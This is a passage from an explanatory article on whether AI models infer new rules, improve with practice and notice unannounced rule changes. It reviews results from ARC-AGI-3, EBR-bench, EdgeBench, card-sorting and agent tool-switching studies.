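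Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the model translated tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. A rule written as an equation is easy to test because it makes a definite prediction about the next move.

In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that let it write and run code. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another to model the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board. This amounts to building an explicit world model during play, though the result measures Astra and its tools together.

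Astra also needed little experience. With OpenAI's settings and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

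This is a very strong result by Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills. But the computation for the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The measure also takes prior knowledge into account, and nobody can determine how much of it Astra had at the start.

### How much the harness contributed

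The test setup was partly responsible for some of the earlier failures. When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

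OpenAI changed both settings so that the system kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

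Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers it fair to use general settings that are available to any customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the providers' settings.

Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when both were tested with the same settings. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With OpenAI's settings, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, even though Astra's games were harder. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objected that those two scores came from different harnesses, but its headline goes too far because the model also improved a lot.

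TNW's best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" and 62.7% at maximum effort. Since there was so little reasoning to preserve at "none", much of the 61-point gap between the two setups presumably came from keeping a better record of the game, which helped Astra more than reasoning at length about each move.

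A harness can help much more if its designers have the games in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an early test of such a harness, which let Opus 4.6 search its own history with code. On a variant of one public game, the score rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another it stayed at 0%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% with Opus 5, presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private.

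The same goes for open-weight models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics processor without internet access. The model tested its ideas with short batches of actions. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which it could still use after its context filled up and was restarted. No weights changed in response to the test games, though one of the selected entries used weights from earlier reinforcement learning.

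So the low scores in ARC Prize's list understate what open models can do with a suitable memory and tools, though they may still fairly measure how well these models cope without such help. Frieder's system was designed for this competition, and its designer supplied some of the understanding of how to explore a new game.

### What caused the jump?

A model with frozen weights can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, at least if it has somewhere to store what it learns. This is strong evidence against the view that a model must change its weights to adapt. It is much weaker evidence that scaling up pretraining alone is enough, because all the successful systems had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

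Nobody outside the companies can separate the causes of these improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without specifying how much each contributed. According to a footnote, the harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder noted that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement. ARC Prize attributes it to stronger logical reasoning, but that does not explain why the reasoning improved.

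Some evidence goes against the strict reading. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest models with pretraining alone still did poorly on the original 2019 puzzles, and it attributes the later progress to reasoning at the time of use. That fits Astra's results in the standard harness, where higher effort mostly helped. But with OpenAI's settings, effort made almost no difference to the score, so long reasoning on each move can't be the whole explanation either.

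The developers may also have trained for this kind of game. ARC Prize had published the format before Anthropic developed Opus 5, and The Decoder suggested that the company could have collected examples of good exploration, rule discovery and recovery from mistakes in similar puzzles, then rewarded those skills with reinforcement learning. This is speculation, but ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers, and train on the successful reasoning.

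If developers did this with games, the result would still have some value. The experiments on task diversity support practice on a very wide range of rule sets, and the private games are different from the public ones by design. But a model trained this way might have learned how studios design small puzzle games, so its success would be weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed as puzzles.

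Guanghan Ning independently tests models on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considered this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type.

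Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. His objection is reasonable, and Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Still, a model that knows the rules before its first move is anticipating rather than learning from the game, so its high score shows little about adaptation.

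### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not present Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. It describes the games as having "a tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, and says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

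Determinism makes structural revision much easier. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, a single contradiction refutes a theory. In a game with chance, like the four-button game with misfires, the player needs repeated presses to tell a new rule from bad luck. The ARC-AGI-3 player can also take as long as it likes over each move, because the board doesn't change until it acts. Later levels may introduce new mechanics, but the games do not test whether a player notices when a rule it relies on stops working without warning.

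The games probably contain few rules that are new at every level of description, because their designers relied on objects, symmetry and gravity so that people could solve them without training. Of the five kinds of change, many of the games may fit best under new combinations of familiar ideas. They are still much harder than the combinations in the grid experiments because the player also has to find the goal.

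### A second test, with chance in it

AutumnBench avoids some of these limits. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces its 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. A player first explores a world with no goal, reward or time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a scene by choosing from six options, reaching a target arrangement, or identifying the moment when a rule changes. Separating exploration from testing matters because a player can win an ordinary game with a wrong theory, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59, but is less likely to pass all three tasks with one.

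Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of task. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one attempt. The models scored higher in the worlds that involved chance, so chance did not seem to be what made the worlds difficult for them.

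The way the models explored may explain part of the gap. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result or change one thing at a time. The models did this much less often. Warrier and colleagues point out that this is a correlation and does not show that more resets would have raised the models' scores.

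The models also had difficulty revising rules they had already inferred. In the tasks with hidden parts, some detected that new observations contradicted their earlier rules but kept using those rules. The models received their full interaction history at every step, so lost observations cannot explain this.

Warrier and colleagues argue that scaling alone will not close the gap, because more computation gave no consistent benefit in 18 of the 43 worlds. The evidence for this is weak. They ranked the five models by cost per problem and checked whether scores rose steadily with cost. But the models came from four companies and differed in many ways besides computation, and with only one attempt per problem, a single unlucky run could break the pattern. A proper test of scaling would compare models that differ only in scale.

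All five models also predate the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Their failures closely resemble those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The successors to those two models overcame most of these failures within months, at least in deterministic games. Running the newest models on AutumnBench would show whether they also retest a surprising result that might be due to chance, and whether they give up a rule when the evidence is against it.

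## Do models get better with practice?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model works out a new game, but not whether it would do better if it played the same game again. A first score mostly reflects initial skill, the knowledge and reasoning ability a model brings to a task. The learning rate is how much the score rises with further attempts. A model with frozen weights can improve only by using its notes and its record of earlier attempts.

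An average over attempts mixes initial skill with learning. The table gives invented scores for four players of the same game.

| Player | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Average | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Newer model | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Newest model | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Human beginner | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 7 | 12 |

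The models' averages rise steadily with release date, although none of the models learned anything by playing. The beginner has the same average as the newer model but is the only player who improved, so the beginner would probably do best in a fifth game.

Results from SpireClimb, a test by the research group Epoch AI, show progress of the kind in the first three rows. Models play Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reported that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The game is nearly ten years old,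 so the models may have read a lot about it. Ou and Chen therefore tested them on a sequel released in 2026 as well, and Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. This suggests the skill is not just knowledge of the old game. But these results compare different models, not one model's early and late runs, so they don't show whether a model learns from practice.

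A program called Amber Eye learned to play Slay the Spire through practice. Its pseudonymous developer, 8e9f, explains in *Amber Eye* that it started with almost no knowledge of the game and adjusted its weights over 13.8 million games. It then won 90 of 100 games at the top difficulty. At an hour a game, a person would need almost 1,600 years of nonstop play to get that much practice. Whether a model can improve within ten or twenty attempts is a harder question.

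### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models get better with practice. Models repeatedly play a text version of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story, takes an experienced person two to four hours, and offers 21 objectives. They have the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can keep notes from one playthrough to the next.

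*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026) reports first results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were given up to 30 playthroughs. Ou and Burnham told the models that only the last fifth would count, so they could experiment in the rest. Scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had reached. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 outscored models from a year earlier, but they did so from the start, like the newer models in the invented table.

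The models' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so taking less fatigue gives a player more rounds. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player acting at random takes 3.5 points per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1 points per round and got fewer than eight rounds, and neither learned to do better.

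The models also explored too little. Before each playthrough, the player chooses a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Ou and Burnham sorted decks into 32 broad types. Every model used one type in at least half of the playthroughs set aside for learning, and some used nothing else. Two older models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1, tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Good notes cannot make up for this, because a model that always plays the same deck gets no evidence about the others.

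To see how much the models would gain from better notes, Ou and Burnham gave them a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, which Ou and Burnham considered modest for what was essentially an answer key. Epoch later tried a guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, and the models improved more. The July gain was probably small in part because the advice was too general. The models could follow a good plan better than the first test indicated, but they weren't finding such plans by themselves.

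An outside audit by Generality Labs at the end of July found similar problems in the notes. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the auditors found that the models left contradictions uncorrected and often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined, because it considers keeping notes in order to be part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable, but Epoch accepts that EBR-bench therefore tests what models do when left alone, and that better-designed software might get more learning out of the same models.

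### The newest models do improve

In late July, Epoch introduced a measure that separates learning from initial skill:

learning score = best of the last two games in a run of ten − best of two games in a separate run of only two

Both games count in the short run, so the model has to do its best immediately. If practice doesn't help, the two results should be about the same. At the time of the audit, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two to three.

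The most recent results largely overturn the July finding. According to Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. (Opus 5.5's five objectives presumably don't count here because they came in a different setting.)

The human results come from a study in July and August, for which Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game. Two dropped out early. Participants played through a text interface, with information as close as possible to what the models had, and could take up to 60 hours. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

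Epoch AI could not measure human learning in quite the same way, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. Instead, it subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from the better of their last two. People knew that the early games didn't count, so they might have taken them less seriously, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch reviewed the transcripts and found no one doing this. "Almost as much as humans" is still a rough comparison, because it rests on only 13 people and two different measures.

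### One very good card

In September, before those results, GPT-6 Astra had improved sharply in a different way. It reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises that researcher's reports. The card lets a player skip much of the game's fatigue management and travel planning. Earlier models had used it without realising its full potential, but the best human player in the study had also exploited it.

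Astra may have learned the trick from experience, by noticing the card's power during a game, writing that down and designing later decks to exploit it. But every model could look up the cards before playing, so Astra may instead have worked out the whole strategy from the card's text, which would count as reasoning and initial skill. A perfect final score is consistent with both explanations. With the card allowed, much higher scores in runs of ten games than in runs of two would be good evidence of learning, though a player might also need a few games to see what the card's text implies.

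Epoch banned the card because it didn't want the test to depend on finding "one weird trick". Astra can still be credited with learning something, since discovering an unintended consequence of the rules can be an excellent result of practice. But Epoch had good reason to change the test, because a player with a perfect score has no room to improve, and one who can bypass fatigue doesn't need to learn to manage it. Epoch found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models, so older results should still be comparable. It reports that since Astra's release, the best models have on average outscored the median person and have occasionally matched the top human players.

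### Half a day on one task

Within a week of Epoch's July report, ByteDance's Seed research team published results that seemed to contradict it. *EdgeBench* (2026) reported that AI agents improved steadily over long periods on 134 tasks. Two of the five models tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers.

The tasks include software projects with thousands of lines of changes, computer-checked proofs, scientific data analysis and complex games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the team recorded their effort. An agent works on a task for at least 12 hours. It can write and run code in its own workspace and submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The study covered about 38,000 hours of work.

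The average score across tasks closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average of the best scores reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway to that ceiling, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. For Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 54.8 points, a halfway time of 0.81 hours and β = 1 reproduce all six published averages between 2 and 12 hours to within 0.3 points. With β = 1, doubling the time doubles the ratio of points won to points left below the ceiling. The agent gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours, but only 5.6 in the next eight. If the same curve continued, 12 more hours would add less than two points.

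Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error below one point. The test is less demanding than it may sound, because Opus 4.8's average rose by only about three points in that period.

### What the smooth curve can hide

ByteDance Seed explains the shape with a model in which each task consists of many small achievements, and each achievement makes related ones easier to reach. If x is the fraction achieved, then

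dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again at the end because little is left to do. Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid curve.

But an agent that learns nothing can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose it just makes independent guesses, and that on a given task it succeeds at a rate of r per hour. The chance that it has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Suppose also that some tasks are easier than others, so that r varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/t_mid. The average success rate is then

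1 − 1 / (1 + t/t_mid) = 1 / (1 + t_mid/t)

which is the log-sigmoid with β = 1. No attempt here benefits from an earlier one. The average rises because the easy tasks tend to fall early and the hard ones late, and because the best score so far can never go down. The close fit is therefore useful for forecasting averages but is not evidence of learning. Nor does it single out one formula, since three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

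ByteDance Seed ran a better test, designed to account for lucky guesses. On 17 tasks, it gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous run of 12 hours or six fresh starts of two hours each, and kept the best result of the six. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh starts 36.1. Earlier work therefore helped with later work, but we can't tell how much of the help came from lessons the model had learned, because each restart also erased the half-finished program or proof.

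The average is also a poor guide to any single task, because individual runs included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and reversals. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that the weakest part was the speed and separation of the two colliding objects. GPT-5.5 then concentrated on the estimate of their mass, and raised the score for that part from 64.2 to 89.0 in 17 submissions. This looks like real learning from evidence, and it is much easier to see in the individual record than in the fitted curve.

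### Is learning speed doubling every three months?

ByteDance Seed also compared models released from September 2025 onwards. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, it chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.9 points out of 100. It defined learning speed as points gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend among the leading models was a doubling roughly every three months.

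Models with similar first scores may still differ in skill, because almost all models do badly on their first attempt at these tasks. A model that is better at programming could gain more in two hours even if it learned no more from each piece of feedback. *EdgeBench* reports that a larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, which suggests they weren't simply submitting more often. But greater programming skill would also raise that share. The trend is good evidence that models are getting much faster at improving their work on a long task, but weaker evidence that their learning rate, separate from skill, is doubling.

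### Why the two tests disagreed

Since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took part in both July studies, the opposite conclusions must come mainly from the tests.

| | EBR-bench | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the next attempt starts from | A new game, with notes and summaries of earlier ones | The current version of the work, with its history |
| Feedback | Events in the game; the model has to discover the objectives | The agent's own tests, and scores or diagnoses from a judge |
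| Number of attempts | 10, in some runs 18 or 30 | No fixed number; 224 in one run |
| Main tools | Card lookup, map, notes | A workspace for writing and running code |
| What counts | The final games | The best result so far |

The first and last rows probably matter most. EdgeBench mainly measures search within one task, and an agent that finds a good solution by chance can keep it. EBR-bench requires the model to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. After a lucky game of Earthborne Rangers, the model has to work out why the game went well, write that down, and repeat the success in a new game from the beginning.

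The number of attempts also changes what a learner has to do. In a run of ten games, a model has eight for learning, so it can't try all 32 types of deck and has to judge most of them from experience with a few. The gravitational-wave agent had room for nearly 200 submissions that made little or no difference. But more games might not have helped the July models, since Epoch stopped doing runs of 18 partly because the extra games had little effect. Tools seem to explain less of the difference, since Ou and Burnham briefly let models run code and saw no significant improvement.

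Keeping more history in context helped Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and hurt it on another. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, it scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. On EBR-bench, it scored 3.4 percentage points higher when the software condensed its history at 250,000 tokens than when the software waited until the context was nearly full. Details of an unfinished program may be worth keeping word for word, whereas a summary of old card games might be more useful than the full record.

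When a system meets a related but different environment, the most important thing is to carry lessons forward. What GPT-5.5 learned about estimating the mass might have helped it with a second gravitational-wave signal, but EdgeBench didn't give it one. EBR-bench tests whether lessons help next time, but only in the same game under the same rules.

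## What happens when the rules change during use?

The rules stay the same in Earthborne Rangers, but systems in ordinary use have no such guarantee, and a change may come without warning. A system then has to detect that the rules it learned no longer hold, which is a different problem from learning rules from scratch. Unlike a beginner, a player who has pressed "up" a hundred times has a lot of evidence about what it does, and after an unannounced change that evidence is misleading.

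### Surprise as an alarm

A model that predicts with probabilities can measure its own mistakes as it goes. The surprise of an event is

surprise = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. This is the log loss from training, computed during use instead. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Take the four-button game in which one press in ten misfires, and a player who is sure of the current rotation. The expected result has a surprise of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Each of the other three results has a surprise of −ln (1/30), or 3.40. As long as the player is right, the average surprise per press is

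0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 3.40 = 0.43

Now the controls switch to another rotation without notice. The result that the player expects happens only once in 30 presses, so the average jumps to

(1/30) × 0.105 + (29/30) × 3.40 = 3.29

A single surprising press is weak evidence of a change, because misfires are common. A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence over several presses:

S_new = max(0, S_old + surprise − k)

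The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. The allowance k lies between the two averages, so S tends to fall while the rules hold and rise after they change. With k = 1.75, an expected result lowers S by about 1.65 and an unexpected one raises it by about 1.65, but S never drops below zero. The table gives the averages for this game, with the delay counted from a switch that happens when S is zero.

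| Threshold (nats) | Presses until a false alarm, if nothing changes | Presses until an alarm after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 110 | 2.1 |
| 4.5 | 1,020 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 9,220 | 4.2 |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms at least nine times rarer and adds about one press of delay. This trade-off is very good here only because the switch is so large. If the misfire rate rose only from 10% to 15%, S would still tend to fall, and this test would take far longer to detect the change.

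After an alarm shows that the old rules no longer fit, the player still has to find the new ones. If the controls have switched to another rotation, a couple of presses will usually identify it. If only up and down have swapped, even the best rotation leaves an average surprise of 1.86 nats when the player uses all four buttons equally. A player that keeps getting alarms under every known rule it tries has good evidence that it needs a structural revision.

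A player can be surprised by a rule change only if it affects something the player both encounters and predicts. A player who presses only "up" and "down" will never notice that left and right have swapped, and one who predicts moves but not rewards will not notice a changed goal. Researchers study a simple version of this difficulty with bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of reward. The player may have to retry a rejected option to discover that its chances have changed. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) therefore combines a change detector, scheduled exploration, and an ordinary learning algorithm that restarts when a change is detected. It proves that the learning algorithm's performance guarantee carries over to changing rewards, provided that the changes are detectable and far enough apart.

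Language models may explore too little for this to work unless they are forced to explore more. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave three older models two equally good options. People in earlier research had split their choices about evenly. At the most predictable output settings, the models scored between 0.90 and 0.97 on a measure of stubbornness. The rewards in this experiment never changed, but a player who sticks to one option would be unlikely to notice if the other improved.

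### When old evidence gets in the way

A frozen model does not necessarily need a separate mechanism to detect rule changes, because it can learn in training to expect them. A model trained only on games with fixed rules does not learn this. Each ordinary press favours the true rotation over any other by 27 to 1. If the rotation switches after 20 such presses, an ideal model of this kind needs 20 presses under the new rotation just to return to even odds between the two, and it needs more if the old rotation held for longer.

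Now suppose that in training the rotation had a 1% chance of switching before each press. The ideal model would never become completely sure of any rotation. When a switch happens, the probability it gives the new rotation rises to 0.09 after one typical press, 0.72 after two and 0.99 after three, no matter how long the old one had lasted. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* found that ordinary networks can learn close to ideal behaviour of this kind when their training sequences contain unannounced switches.

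So scaled-up training can prepare a model to notice rule changes as well as to infer rules, if the training data contain such changes. Without such training, a long context can make performance worse, as it did in the grid worlds where records collected under the wrong rules were worse than no records.

### Switching between known rules

Since the 1940s, psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure how well people switch rules. The player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and is told only whether the match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without notice.

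Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave text and picture versions of the test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A player completed a rule by making five correct matches in a row. Each completed rule scored five divided by the number of guesses it took, and unfinished rules scored zero. When they could see their earlier guesses, as the models could, eleven people averaged 0.84, or about six guesses per rule.

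On the text version, the best models matched or beat the human participants. The weaker models had trouble with pictures, but they made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

This is good evidence that models can switch between rules they know, but this kind of change is easy. The instructions told the human players that the rule would change, and there were only three or four possible rules. The task is like working out which of the four rotations now applies. The test is also famous enough that the models' training data probably included descriptions of it.

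In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether a player grasps that several rules change together. The player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words flip without notice. After a flip, a player who learned each word separately will get every word wrong once, while one who has understood the structure needs only one mistake to flip all the other answers.

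Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing this kind of inference if the player did significantly better than chance on the second new word. People met this standard more often than models did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the study excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80%. In the sessions that did show inference, after a single mistake, people recovered to over 90% accuracy and models to about 80%.

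The results partly support scaling. Among 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones showed inference more often (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of size). But when Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on similar sequences with different words and orders, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76% with no change in model size.

They also tried changing the representation directly, using an extra training objective that pushed the models to encode each part of the task consistently, whatever the other parts were. These parts included which set of answers was in force. This raised the share to 43%, even though the models did not practise predicting the task's sequences. It is some of the best evidence so far that a better-organised representation can itself help a model adapt. However, both repairs prepared the models for the same kind of reversal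 used in the test.

### Agents whose tools or rules change

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, face changes that are harder to recognise. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models a scheduling job with three groups of equivalent tools, but only one group worked at a time. The working group could change without notice during the 90 turns, and tools from the other groups returned a bare failure message. In control runs, the same group worked throughout.

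Ye measured how often the agent completed a turn by using a working tool, and how much it concentrated its calls on the working group of tools. The second score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the right group after each change point, so a perfect score is 1. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, change to a group that had never worked before | Concentration score | Concentration score with the instruction |
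|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had a low concentration score because it kept calling several groups at once. This wastes calls but is a sensible precaution when tools may fail, and GPT-5.5 completed most turns. The two weaker models often kept using tools that no longer worked. One sentence of advice largely fixed the routing of the two stronger models, so they could evidently switch but did not do so by default. The same advice hardly helped the two weaker models. Ye did not compare the models with humans.

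In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the rules themselves harder to find. In settings such as finance and healthcare, the agent receives a list of numbers and chooses one of four actions, from mild to drastic. A hidden rule determines which action gets the highest reward. The rule uses only some of the numbers and combines them in one of four ways that the agent knows in advance. The agent can invent test cases and see the reward each action would get. Partway through, without notice, the rule stops using one number and starts using another, and the effect of a third number reverses.

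Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of eight models with 67, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 62, on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. Six models had learned enough before the change for their scores to fall after it. They dropped by an average of 27 points immediately, and in the last two rounds were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, the agent described exactly the same rule before and after the change. Agents were worse at noticing when a familiar number's effect had reversed than when different numbers had begun to matter.

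When Wang and colleagues forced the agents to explore more, the average number of distinct tests rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by two points. Scores rose by about nine points when the agents could look back at the cases they had already decided, which the standard set-up deletes. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the harness, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. Removing the rule change raised scores by only six points on average and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's score, which means that many errors came from not having learned the first rule properly. Wang and colleagues reported no human scores and did not test the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

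An agent can also bring outdated assumptions to a job from its training. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve and changed something its solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The goal stayed the same, and the task was still solvable. The change was in place from the start, so the agent had no earlier experience of the job to unlearn, but nobody told it about the change.

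On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53% when the rules changed. GPT-5.5 dropped from 97% to 75%. Describing the change in the instructions recovered an average of 72% of the loss, so most of the difficulty was in working out what was wrong and responding to it unaided. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised that something was unusual in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok in only 47%.

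Singh and colleagues then compared ways of training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same amount of data. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success on such tasks from 36% to 57%, but its success on changed tasks only from 7% to 11%. When half of the training tasks had altered environments, the model reached 60% on ordinary tasks and 29% on changed ones. Also training it to label the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised its success on changed tasks to 38%. Practice with changed conditions therefore taught the model to cope with new examples of them, which more practice on ordinary tasks mostly did not.

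A different approach is to write the rules down so that the agent can test and discard them. The agent *EvoBelief* (2026) does this in small grid worlds. In one run, it confirmed by experiment that a door opened when it held the blue key, then found a counterexample and discarded that rule within three decisions. The replacement rule also took account of whether the door was locked. After the rules of one world changed silently, EvoBelief matched a comparison agent for the first few episodes, then outperformed it after adopting a new rule. This is promising, but these worlds are much simpler than the command line.

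### Storms stronger than any in training

AI weather models learn from decades of records to predict how the atmosphere will change. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested one such model, FourCastNet, on grey swans, events that are possible but too rare to appear in the training data. They trained one version on all the records from 1979 to 2015, one on the same records without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and others on records that left out such cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested every version on forecasting Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

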